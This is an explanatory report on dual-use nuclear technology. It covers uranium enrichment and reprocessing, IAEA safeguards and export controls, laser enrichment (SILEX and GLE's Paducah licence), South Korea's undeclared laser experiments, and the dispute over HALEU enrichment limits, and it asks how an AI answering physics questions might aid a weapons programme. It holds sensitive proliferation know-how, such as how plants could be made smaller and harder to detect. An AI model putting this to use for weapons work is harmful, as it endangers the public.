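# Dual-use overlap in energy, materials and nuclear technology

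## What civilian technology and weapons have in common

Dual-use technology serves both civilian and weapons purposes. Nuclear power is the best-known case, because the processes that make fuel for power stations can also make the material for bombs. Fusion research, materials science, battery chemistry and precision manufacturing have smaller overlaps with weapons work. Advanced AI gives the problem a new form, because if an AI could answer any question in physics or chemistry, someone would have to work out which answers would also help build a weapon.

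The system in that question is an answerer, an AI system that only answers questions. Writers on AI safety often call it an oracle. An answerer cannot order parts, run a laboratory or ship uranium. It can cause harm only if a person reads its answer and acts on it, and that person still faces every physical obstacle the answer doesn't remove. For nuclear weapons, the biggest obstacle has been getting the material.

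### Fissile material and the two routes to it

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy along with two or three more neutrons. A chain reaction needs at least one of those neutrons, on average, to split another nucleus, as the physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*. Reactors and weapons both use this chain reaction, but a reactor holds it steady while a weapon lets it multiply.

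Arms-control specialists use "fissile material" to mean material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, chiefly highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Physicists use "fissile" more broadly, for any isotope (a variant of an element with a particular number of neutrons) that slow neutrons can split. Ordinary reactor fuel contains uranium that is fissile in the physicists' sense, but nobody could make a bomb from that fuel without processing it much further.

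Neither material occurs naturally in usable form. Mined uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own, and about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. Enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, is difficult because the two isotopes are chemically identical, so no reagent reacts with only one of them. Today's commercial plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it through long chains of centrifuges, each of which separates the isotopes very slightly using their tiny difference in mass.

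The other route begins inside a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Some of the plutonium remains when operators remove the used fuel. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, they can be separated chemically, which is called reprocessing, but used fuel is intensely radioactive. Holdren judges reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment, and a state that takes this route also needs a reactor.

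Both routes have ordinary civilian purposes. Enrichment makes fuel for most of the world's power reactors, and reprocessing recovers plutonium that some countries use as fuel. A centrifuge works the same way whether the uranium is for fuel or weapons. The United States separates its civilian from its military uranium partly by the promises attached to it. According to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog agency, uranium for national security purposes must generally be free of any promise to a foreign country that it will be used only for peaceful purposes. The same audit describes two Tennessee Valley Authority reactors that generate electricity for the public and also produce tritium, a form of hydrogen, for the weapons stockpile.

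A weapon also needs design, engineering and assembly, but controls concentrate on the nuclear material, partly because that is the part outsiders can detect. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that the final work of making a weapon can go on in small or scattered facilities. Enrichment and reprocessing tend to need large plants or to give off detectable traces, so monitoring them both constrains a weapons programme and gives warning of one.

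The other reason is that nuclear material is much scarcer than knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, held workshops with nuclear security experts during 2025. Its summary, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), identifies access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor. This is somewhat reassuring about an AI that answers questions. But the workshops dealt with sabotage and theft from civilian facilities, which are concerns about criminals and terrorists. A government with its own uranium and engineers doesn't need to steal anything. Its difficulty is building and running a plant, and good answers could help more with that.

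### The enrichment scale

Four points on the scale matter for almost every dispute about nuclear fuel.

| Material | Share of uranium-235 | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | About 0.7% | Feed for enrichment plants; fuel for a few reactor types, such as Canada's Candu |
| Ordinary power-reactor fuel | About 3–5% | Most power reactors now running |
| High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) | 10–20% | Some research reactors; many advanced reactor designs |
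| Highly enriched uranium | 20% and above | US naval reactors, some research reactors, weapons (usually at 90% or more) |

The 20 percent line comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) classes all uranium above the line as "direct use" material, meaning that a weapon-maker would not have to enrich it further. All uranium below the line, including HALEU, counts as low-enriched. Sources differ on where the HALEU band starts. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, starts it at 5 percent in *Uranium Enrichment*, while Holdren gives the 10-to-20 range in the table. Specialists disagree more seriously about whether HALEU near the top of the band deserves the lighter treatment that "low-enriched" implies.

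The separative work unit, or SWU, is a better measure of how far apart these materials are than percentages, which are misleading on their own. Eurostat's *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021) defines it as the standard measure of the effort required to separate uranium isotopes, and enrichment companies sell their services by the SWU. Making one kilogram of power-reactor fuel at 4.5 percent uranium-235 from natural uranium takes about 6.9 SWU if the plant leaves 0.25 percent uranium-235 in its waste. Leaving less in the waste takes more separative work but uses less natural uranium, so plants adjust the waste level as the prices of the two change.

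A large power reactor needs roughly 140,000 SWU a year, and the World Nuclear Association put world enrichment capacity in 2022 at about 61.5 million SWU a year. The number of SWU needed for a given job depends only on the concentrations going in and coming out, so a better machine can reduce the cost, electricity or floor space per SWU but not the number of SWU.

Enriching natural uranium to the 4.5 percent uranium-235 used in power-reactor fuel takes most of the separative work needed to reach the 90 percent used in weapons. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, while reactor fuel has about 21. Most of the unwanted uranium-238 has therefore been removed by that stage, and each later step handles much less material. Other governments worry about a commercial enrichment plant even when it has only ever made fuel, because a state with a stock of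 that fuel and a plant that could enrich it again has already done most of the work.

### What inspectors and export officials can see

The legal foundation is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. It recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promise to negotiate towards disarmament and not to help others get nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections. In return, the treaty protects every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and it does not ban civilian enrichment or reprocessing. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

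So a state can come quite close to a weapon without breaking a rule. In terms Allison and Herzog borrow from the political scientist Vipin Narang, a government may hedge by building up its technical ability under a lawful civilian programme, hide a weapons effort, or sprint openly for a bomb. An open sprint from civilian capability to a weapon is also called breakout. A member may even leave the treaty first, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. Iranian members of parliament were debating an exit in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

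The treaty has no inspectors of its own. The IAEA uses inspections and accounting, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state declares its material and facilities, and inspectors compare the records with what they find and leave seals and cameras in place. Under the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, the IAEA aims to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere else in the country. The last is by far the hardest to detect. The agency acknowledges in its glossary that absolute assurance is impossible and offers "credible assurances" instead.

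Nuclear safeguards exclude some activities, materials and facilities by design. Ordinary safeguards procedures do not cover mining and ore processing. A state may withdraw material from safeguards for a non-weapon military use, such as submarine propulsion, after making an arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at the civilian facilities they choose to offer.

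After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq discovered an extensive secret weapons programme that safeguards had largely missed. Safeguards agreements already covered undeclared material, but inspectors had concentrated on the sites that governments declared. To address this, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it reports on much more, including its uranium mines and its exports of specified equipment, and gives inspectors wider access. Acceptance is voluntary. By the IAEA's count, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025 also had Additional Protocols.

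Even with the protocol, it takes time for the agency to reach its most favourable finding, the "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This finding implies that inspectors found no sign of a hidden programme. According to a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, on the agency's report for 2025, 75 states had that conclusion and evaluation was still under way for 63 more.

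All of this assumes that inspectors can get in. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day. But on 13 June Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in later that month. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA (2026) had told its board in June 2026 that it could not effectively carry out its safeguards duties anywhere in Iran except at the Bushehr power station. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Western governments were still pressing for access in November. The inspectors' knowledge went out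 of date because they lost access, not because of any clever technology.

Export controls are national rules on selling sensitive goods, software and know-how abroad, and two groups of governments coordinate them. The Zangger Committee keeps a "trigger list" of nuclear items that members will export only if the buyer accepts safeguards on the material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a similar list and a second one for dual-use items, which have ordinary industrial uses but could make a major contribution to a weapon. Licensing officers review applications that name a buyer and state a purpose, so they don't see what a country makes for itself or what a smuggler ships under a false description. The network of the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to several governments before it was exposed in the early 2000s.

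The suppliers' rules cover technology as well as hardware, but they exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Governments wrote those exemptions for universities and journals, and had no reason to consider a machine that might produce basic research on request.

### Four ways a civilian advance can help

A civilian advance can help a weapons effort by supplying material, supplying equipment, replacing skill or hiding activity. Existing controls handle some of these much better than others.

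Civilian nuclear technology helps weapons programs most directly by supplying material. A fuel cycle that circulates more highly enriched uranium, or separates plutonium for reuse, leaves less work for anyone who diverts some of it to make a weapon. Safeguards also handle this kind of help best, because inspectors can weigh and count the material.

When software replaces human skill, there is no physical material to weigh. Software can do calculations that once took a specialist team, and an AI model can explain what a textbook leaves out. Allison and Herzog think that language models may guide less experienced staff through difficult work and so weaken the barrier of tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and never fully write down. They cite a sceptic, Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes. They reply that general-purpose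 AI is already everywhere, so most states will have people who can use it. That seems right about using AI, but it is much less clear that the same reasoning applies to running an enrichment plant. They support their case with argument and analogy, not with evidence from an observed programme.

Export controls have traditionally focused on equipment. Factories have good reasons to buy precise machine tools and 3D printers, but the same machines may let a country make a part it would once have had to import. A licensing officer then sees only the sale of a general-purpose machine, perhaps years before the part is made, or no sale at all.

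Hiding nuclear activity weakens safeguards even when it doesn't make a weapon easier to build, because safeguards deter cheating mainly through the risk of early detection. Centrifuges, for example, replaced gaseous diffusion and use about a fiftieth of the electricity for each SWU, according to the World Nuclear Association. Companies wanted lower electricity bills, but the same efficiency meant that a secret plant could be smaller and draw far less power, making it easier to hide. Allison and Herzog try to measure the balance between concealment and detection with an index that subtracts the world's ability to detect a programme from a state's ability to conceal one. They chose the starting values by assumption, to give detection a clear lead, and they present the index as an aid to thinking, not a forecast.

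An answerer can replace skill directly because its answers supply expertise. It can affect material, equipment and concealment only when somebody builds what an answer describes. A small group with no uranium would therefore still face its main obstacle, which is getting the material. But if a state already has an enrichment industry and a reason to keep open the option of building weapons, an answer describing a cheaper or more compact way to separate isotopes could affect skill, material, equipment and concealment.

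## Laser enrichment of uranium

Laser enrichment is the one near-commercial method of separating isotopes whose developers promise plants smaller and cheaper than centrifuge plants. Atoms and molecules absorb light only at particular wavelengths, which differ very slightly between isotopes. An operator can tune a laser to a wavelength that uranium-235 absorbs and uranium-238 mostly doesn't. The absorbed light changes the uranium-235 in a way that lets equipment separate it.

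The leading laser enrichment process is SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation). The Australian company Silex Systems developed it, and the US-based firm Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) holds the exclusive licence to use it on uranium. The underlying physics is public, but the engineering details are secret for commercial and security reasons, according to *SILEX*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

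### Comparison with centrifuges

Public information suggests that each stage in a SILEX plant separates the isotopes more than a centrifuge does, so a plant would need fewer stages, though not fewer SWU. A plant with fewer stages can be smaller and might produce highly enriched uranium sooner after a government decided on breakout. *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, raises both concerns.

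The evidence on how much electricity laser enrichment uses is mixed. NTI reports that developers expect laser plants to use less than centrifuge plants. But the laser plant that GLE once planned at Wilmington, North Carolina, would have used about as much, according to *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013), a ruling by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States. The ruling also found that the plant would have been only a third to a half smaller than a centrifuge plant. Those figures describe an older design, and CSIS notes that outsiders have had little chance to verify the newer claims. If the figures still hold roughly true, lasers would save far less electricity than centrifuges did when they replaced gaseous diffusion and cut electricity use about fiftyfold. That switch,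 a generation ago, already caused much of the loss of visibility that people fear from lasers.

Laser enrichment plants may be harder to recognise than centrifuge plants. Inspectors know what a centrifuge hall looks like, and export controls cover many of the specialised parts inside it. A laser plant could resemble an ordinary industrial building, and more of its equipment is also used in medicine, research and manufacturing. Buying equipment for a laser programme might therefore raise less suspicion than buying centrifuge parts.

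### SILEX from Australia to Kentucky

Several governments tried laser enrichment and gave up. The United States spent decades on a different laser method before the company that inherited the work dropped it in 1999. France ended a similar programme a few years later. The US Energy Department also planned a plant in the 1980s to separate plutonium isotopes, but cancelled it.

SILEX survived, and moving it from Australia to the United States required an agreement between the two governments. As part of that process, the State Department assessed the proliferation risks in 1999. The US Energy Secretary classified the technology in June 2001. The entire public record of that decision is five sentences long, according to CounterPunch's *Secrets and Shortcuts* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the secrecy.

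GLE, then controlled by GE Hitachi, received a licence for the Wilmington plant in September 2012. Low uranium prices stalled the project, and GLE never built the plant. The company gave up the licence in January 2021, as GE Hitachi transferred ownership to Silex Systems (51 percent) and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco (49 percent). The NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*, a page on the company's licensing history, records that a test loop in Wilmington kept running under the new owners and progressed from bench-scale work to an industrial-sized separator.

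In 2025 GLE completed a large demonstration there. The company rates the technology at level 6 on a nine-level technical readiness scale, which usually means a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. This doesn't show that a full plant can run profitably for years.

GLE now wants to build a laser enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, beside a closed government enrichment plant that left behind a large stock of depleted uranium. GLE would use lasers to recover the uranium-235 that remains in this waste. The company completed its application in June 2025, and the NRC began its formal review that August. When the final environmental statement came out in October 2026, the head of Silex Systems expected a licence in early 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulatory milestone for US laser enrichment plant* (2026).

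The NRC issued the licence on 30 November 2026 after a 16-month review, two months ahead of schedule. It allows GLE to provide up to 6 million SWU a year and to enrich uranium to as much as 8 percent uranium-235, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). At roughly 140,000 SWU per large reactor, that would supply about 43 reactors. But GLE has not yet made a final decision to invest. Mercer (2026), in *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years*, puts the cost at $1.76 billion and the target for commercial production at 2030. As of December 2026, the project consists of the licence, a customer agreement with Cameco and some early site work.

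A second company, LIS Technologies, is preparing a demonstration at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, of a laser process that it describes as the only one of US origin. In October 2026 it announced that its first uranium had arrived (LIS Technologies, 2026). A week later it announced that the NRC had approved its "standard practice procedures plan" (LIS Technologies, 2026), the kind of document in which enrichment companies set out how they will protect classified material.

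The US government is paying for new enrichment capacity because domestic plants supply only about 4.8 million of the roughly 13 million separative work units that American reactors use each year, and waivers for Russian imports end on 1 January 2028. It has awarded billions of dollars to projects led by General Matter, American Centrifuge Operating and Orano, and has also funded Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), so lasers are one of several options it is backing. If GLE's laser process, SILEX, failed, utilities could still buy from new centrifuge plants, such as the one Orano wants to build in Tennessee.

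### The proliferation argument

Critics of laser enrichment worry that a small plant would be easy to hide. NTI cites a 2016 estimate that a laser plant able to make enough weapons-grade uranium for at least one bomb a year could be smaller than a basketball court. Commercial centrifuge plants often cover tens of thousands of square metres, but they each serve dozens of reactors, and a secret centrifuge plant would be far smaller. The fair comparison is between secret laser and centrifuge plants of equal output. Outsiders can estimate that difference in size only by making assumptions about how well SILEX works, since the real figures are classified.

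Critics also worry that a working plant would remove much of other governments' doubt about laser enrichment, even if it revealed no classified details. For decades, those governments had reason to be discouraged, because rich countries with excellent laser scientists had tried the technology and stopped.

A foreign demonstration of laser enrichment can make a government's own laser programme much easier to justify, even if the foreign engineers share nothing about their method. Suppose the government initially thinks its programme has a one in ten chance of working, so the programme is worth its cost only if success would be worth more than ten times that cost. If the demonstration raises the estimated chance to one in two, success has to be worth only twice the cost.

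A letter from POGO, a watchdog group, and others quotes a 1999 US government assessment to support the view that success with SILEX could encourage countries seeking weapons. Some members of the public argued to the NRC that a process doesn't have to be profitable to help a weapons programme. It only has to work, they said, and even an inefficient pilot plant could show whether it does. By this reasoning, the 2025 demonstration has already revealed most of the information, and the Paducah licence adds little.

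A demonstration also shows how hard the work is. GLE's large demonstration came 26 years after the 1999 assessment, even though the company had a willing government and a legal supply of uranium throughout. Low prices and a change of owner explain part of the delay. Even so, a foreign government studying the record would learn that the method can work but may take a long time.

Defenders of the technology point to this difficulty, along with classification and supply-chain controls. CSIS considers the obstacles prohibitive for terrorist groups and worries instead about states with advanced industries, naming Iran as an example. NTI accepts that a covert programme would need highly specialised expertise and that many states would struggle to get suitable lasers, but still concludes that the technology "would certainly lower the barrier for a motivated actor". "Certainly" is too strong, because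 no state is known to have produced a weapon's worth of uranium with lasers and the performance data that could settle the matter are secret.

Classification protects the engineering details, but it also hinders safeguards. In 2013 NRC staff were still working with the Energy Department to determine whether international inspectors could do meaningful work at a laser plant without seeing classified equipment. If the United States keeps its first laser plants closed to the IAEA, as it is entitled to do, inspectors will have little experience with such plants when they have to look for one elsewhere.

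Both CSIS and NTI want tighter export controls on specialised laser equipment. CSIS also wants detection methods designed for laser plants, and NTI suggests requiring states to declare more of their laser work to the IAEA. All of these measures are complicated by the many legitimate buyers of lasers. A rule broad enough to catch a patient government would also cover many hospitals and factories. A narrower rule would require officials to know which specifications matter, and publishing those specifications would give proliferators a hint.

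### The dispute over licensing

In November 2010 the American Physical Society, the main professional body for US physicists, asked the NRC to change its rules to require every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing licence to assess the proliferation risks of building and running the plant. The society wanted the regulator to ask, for instance, whether someone could build such a plant undetected and whether it needed any unusual components that governments could track. It argued that the existing process scattered such questions across an application and never brought them together.

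The NRC received 2,389 responses to the petition, most of them identical emails supporting it. NRC staff issued the Wilmington licence while the petition was still pending. The commission then denied the petition in 2013.

The NRC's main reason was that a company has no access to intelligence about foreign weapons programmes and so cannot judge how its technology might spread. The State Department and other agencies can make that judgment, and the NRC said they had already assessed SILEX before letting it into the country. The NRC also cited its own rules on guarding material, vetting staff and protecting secrets. In reply to the claim that lasers could be a "game changer", it described the Wilmington design, which needed nearly 100 acres and a main building of about 600,000 square feet. It said it knew of no enrichment technology too small or too efficient to detect.

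The point about intelligence is a good one, but the point about size misses the petitioners' concern. They feared that another government might secretly build a small plant, and the size of a large plant in North Carolina is little guide to that risk. The 1999 assessment did not address this concern either. It dealt with the terms on which the United States and Australia would share the technology, and the NRC itself acknowledged that such assessments do not address its licensing decisions. No particular body was therefore responsible for assessing how a commercial licence would affect other countries' interest in lasers.

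The NRC took no position on whether success would encourage imitators. It said that the feasibility a licence might demonstrate "is not a consideration in the NRC licensing process", and that other governments' choices would depend on many things, including money, expertise and political will. One commenter raised the difficulty for the petitioners that the technology might go to another country if the United States refused a licence. The NRC accepted that this could happen but said it did not consider this either.

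In the American Physical Society's *APS Disappointed in NRC Rejection of Petition Urging Barriers to Proliferation* (2013), Francis Slakey, who had filed the petition, called the decision "unfortunate". According to *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2013), a memorandum recording the vote, the commissioners did make one concession, instructing NRC staff to review the rules periodically so that the rules could cope with enrichment technologies the agency had never licensed.

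By 2026 at least some local opponents of the Paducah project were instead questioning whether the government's 2016 deal to supply GLE with depleted uranium was legal. The Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental group, asked for a hearing on the issue, according to WKMS's *Kentucky environmental group petitions for federal hearing on GLE's nuclear license request* (2026). The NRC staff argued that the commission should reject that request and another from a local resident.

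### South Korea's undeclared experiments

The best-documented safeguards case involving lasers comes from South Korea. The IAEA asked to visit a laser research centre at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in Daejeon in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. It admitted inspectors in March 2004, a month after its Additional Protocol took effect, but did not let them take environmental samples. It maintained that its laser research involved no nuclear material.

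In August 2004 South Korea reversed that account in its first declaration under the protocol, disclosing that scientists at the institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes three experiments that produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. Enrichment averaged about 10 percent but reached 77 percent, well above the 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium. About 14 scientists took part. South Korea said that only the institute's president had authorised the work and that the government had just learned of it.

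The experiments grew out of a project to separate isotopes of non-nuclear elements, and some of the equipment was later returned to that use. A visitor who saw the lasers but took no samples could not easily have told which purpose they served. The uranium, also undeclared, came from an unreported stock of about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal that the country had produced in the 1980s.

The same IAEA report covers a second secret experiment, in which South Korean scientists separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982. Inspectors found traces of that work in samples they took in 1997, although South Korea did not admit to it until 2004. The inspectors had no such evidence of the laser enrichment. The agency was suspicious enough to ask for visits, but it learned what had happened because a new legal duty led South Korea to disclose it. A government determined to keep the secret might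 have made a false declaration or never accepted the protocol.

The case also shows how far a laboratory result is from a weapon. South Korea had begun basic laser research in the 1960s and received foreign help, yet its experiments yielded only a fraction of a gram. The IAEA's board judged the failure to report "of serious concern" but also noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued (IAEA, 2004).

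### What a better answer would change

Suppose a system knew more about lasers and photochemistry (chemistry driven by light) than any human specialist. If a government trusted it, an answer that some laser method would work at industrial scale would be as encouraging as seeing a foreign plant, even if nobody had built one. An answer that the method was a dead end would discourage the government. Even a yes or no without technical detail could therefore influence whether a government pursues the method.

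More detailed answers could shorten development. GLE spent years getting from bench-scale tests to an industrial separator, and presumably spent some of that time on problems that better calculations would have solved. Explaining the general physics adds little because it is already in textbooks, but an answer that reconstructed the secret engineering would add much more.

Many questions fall between those two, because lasers also separate isotopes for civilian uses. How much an answer about another element would help someone working on uranium probably depends on the method, so a rule that treated all laser isotope separation alike would be either too strict or too loose. The NRC said in 2013 that the laser process Silex Systems used for silicon and zirconium was different from its uranium technology. But in South Korea, the same team moved from other elements to uranium and back again,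 using much of the same equipment.

US law partly covers such inventions. Anyone in the United States who discovers something useful for producing fissile material must report it to the Energy Department, unless they have applied for a patent. The department then decides what to classify. The rule works only if inventors understand what they have found. A chemist who asks an AI about selective absorption might receive a useful uranium process without recognising it, and users in other countries would have no duty to report one.

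Whoever received the answer would still need uranium, suitable lasers and a plant that ran reliably. The uranium need not be in the gaseous compound that centrifuge plants use and safeguards already cover, since the South Korean scientists worked with another form. CSIS finds some reassurance in the need for uranium, but its argument that any enrichment must begin with that compound is too sweeping. Still, the need for uranium would hold back a small group far more than a state with its own supply.

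Such a state could probably also build centrifuges, which are a proven method. Iran, the country CSIS names, has enriched uranium with them for years. An excellent answer about lasers might help a government like that build a smaller plant that is harder to recognise, but it can already enrich uranium.

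## Fuels for advanced reactors

Most countries with nuclear power have no enrichment plant, so the type of fuel they import matters more to them than new enrichment methods, such as laser enrichment. Many of the reactors that companies hope to build and export would use fuel that is closer to weapons material than today's ordinary fuel. Some need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), and others would use plutonium recovered from used fuel.

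### Why designers want HALEU

A small core loses more of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going through its surface, and a higher share of uranium-235 makes up for the loss. Richer fuel also lasts longer because it contains more uranium-235 to use up before the operator must replace it. *DNN Sentinel* (2026), a newsletter from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), lists smaller designs, longer operating cycles and greater efficiency as the attractions of richer fuel. The NNSA, part of the Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and also works to stop others from getting them.

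The type of fuel, as well as the reactor's size, can affect how much enrichment a reactor needs. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, describe TRISO, a popular fuel made of grains less than a millimetre across inside protective layers. TRISO survives extreme temperatures, so it makes accidents less dangerous and lets a reactor supply very hot steam or gas to industry. But the uranium-238 in it absorbs more neutrons, and designers compensate with extra uranium-235. They think the larger TRISO reactors could probably use uranium enriched to less than 10 percent, but the smaller ones could not.

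Fast reactors need richer fuel at any size. Most reactors use water or graphite to slow their neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. A fast reactor doesn't slow its neutrons, so it needs a higher concentration of fissile atoms to sustain a chain reaction. Cosgrove and Read put the requirement above 12 percent if those atoms are uranium-235. Natrium, the fast reactor that TerraPower plans for Wyoming, would use fuel averaging 18.5 percent, and Oklo's smaller Aurora would use 19.75 percent. The figures for these two reactors come from the physicist Edwin Lyman, as Maize reported in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*.

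HALEU is still scarce. GAO found that estimates of US demand vary and that supply may fall short in the near term. The Energy Department has awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to build production capacity. In the meantime, the government is making some HALEU by diluting highly enriched uranium that the military no longer needs. In March 2026 it also brought home 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from a closed Japanese research facility, the largest international uranium shipment the responsible NNSA office had ever handled. According to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026), the department then promised some of its supply to NASA, for a nuclear-powered mission to Mars, and to the company Radiant, for a very small reactor that will serve the US Air Force.

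### Where the 20 percent line came from

Fuel enriched to 19.75 percent counts as low-enriched because it is just below the 20 percent limit. The officials who first set that limit did not think everything below it was harmless.

In 1954 the United States was preparing to export research reactors under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to decide how highly enriched their fuel could be. Research reactors work better with more enriched fuel, so the commission wanted the highest enrichment it could safely allow. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*, a post by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts, recounts this history. Lawrence Hafstad, the commission's head of reactor development, reported advice from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that uranium enriched to 10 percent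 did not suit any practical weapon. He recommended against exporting uranium enriched above 20 percent. He would allow exports between 10 and 20 percent if each country's total stayed under a cap.

The first exports stayed within the limits on both concentration and quantity. The United States later dropped the quantity limit and kept the concentration limit.

The 20 percent threshold entered American security rules separately, in a history traced by Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) in the *Science* article that reopened the question. A study in the mid-1960s led the commission to exempt any quantity of uranium enriched below 20 percent from its strictest domestic requirements, and the NRC adopted the threshold in 1979. Why officials set aside the earlier advice is unclear because the details remain secret, but Kemp and colleagues offer some plausible reasons. HALEU was rare, and regulators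 thought thieves were unlikely to rob several research reactors at once. An industry panel advising the commission also expected future power reactors to run on plutonium, which would have made HALEU seem a minor concern by comparison.

Governments did not always keep to the 20 percent limit. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union courted allies by exporting research reactors that ran on weapons-grade uranium to about forty countries. The United States revived the limit for new exports after India's nuclear test in 1974. After the September 2001 attacks, it worked with Russia to convert the exported reactors to fuel enriched to 19.75 percent, according to IPFM. HALEU was the safe replacement for weapons-grade uranium in that campaign, so engineers who spent years on the conversions might understandably find it odd to hear HALEU described as a danger.

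### The case for a lower line

Kemp wrote the *Science* article with Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, Mark Deinert, Frank von Hippel and Richard Garwin, a designer of the first hydrogen bomb. They argue that the practical limit for weapons is below 20 percent enrichment, and estimate from open sources that somebody could make a practical weapon from uranium enriched above about 12 percent.

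According to Kemp and colleagues, what has changed since the 1950s is mostly the amount of HALEU involved. A single research reactor holds too little to matter much, but a power reactor might hold enough for a weapon. The US government is now helping to pay for more than ten designs that would use HALEU in large quantities. Kemp and colleagues add that computer tools for weapons design have spread widely, so preventing weapons development depends more on controlling the material.

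International inspection also uses the 20 percent enrichment threshold. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of fresh highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium within about a month. For low-enriched uranium, including HALEU, the goal is about a year, because the agency assumes that a state would have to enrich the material further before using it in a weapon. If HALEU could be used without further enrichment, a year would be too long.

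Kemp and colleagues wanted Congress to order a new study by weapons-laboratory experts and have an independent body check the result. They also proposed restricting power-reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12 percent uranium-235, which they thought would let many designs go ahead at modest cost. If industry kept using richer fuel, they wanted much stronger security around it. US and international rules sort nuclear material into three categories by how useful it is for making a bomb. Guards must prevent the theft of Category I material, but for Category II they aim only to detect a theft early. HALEU is never classed above Category II, in any quantity.

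In the article's most quoted passage, Kemp and colleagues warn that countries with unrestricted HALEU "would be only days away from a bomb". They offer no evidence for that timescale. It could hold only for a state that had already designed and built everything else in secret, which would take most countries far longer than days. A more defensible claim is that a country with unrestricted HALEU would no longer need an enrichment plant, the part of a weapons program that outsiders are most likely to notice.

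### The case against

In an open letter that September, the American Nuclear Society (2024), the main US professional body for nuclear engineers, replied that research reactors worldwide had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It thought Kemp's group had ignored how hard it would be to make a weapon from HALEU, which it said might be impossible with some types of fuel. It also objected to the United States redefining weapons-usable uranium on its own when the existing definition came from decades of international work.

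Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel replied in *Science* in January 2025, in an exchange that Maize summarises. They wrote that inspectors developed their standards when HALEU existed only in small amounts, so the good record of research reactors provides little evidence about power reactors. Their reply is fair, because power reactors would involve much larger stocks.

 They also noted that the United States set the early limits on HALEU exports by itself, before any international standard existed.

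Cosgrove and Read dispute the estimate, arguing that its formula suits much more highly enriched uranium and becomes unreliable at HALEU's enrichment. They also revisit testimony by J. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons theory at Los Alamos, on whom Kemp's group relied. Mark told Congress in 1984 that an explosive using uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent was possible to imagine on paper, but he added that "the penalties, however, are quite tremendous". Kemp and colleagues reported his view without that caveat.

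Cosgrove and Read's better argument is that Kemp's group gave only one sentence to the social benefits of more highly enriched fuel, which must be weighed against the added risk when choosing a limit. That sentence relied on a workshop on microreactors, the smallest kind of reactor, where one analysis found little economic reason to enrich fuel above roughly 10 percent. The finding doesn't cover fast reactors, which could not be fueled with uranium under a 12 percent limit. Their designers would have to abandon them or turn to plutonium, which would hardly reduce the risk.

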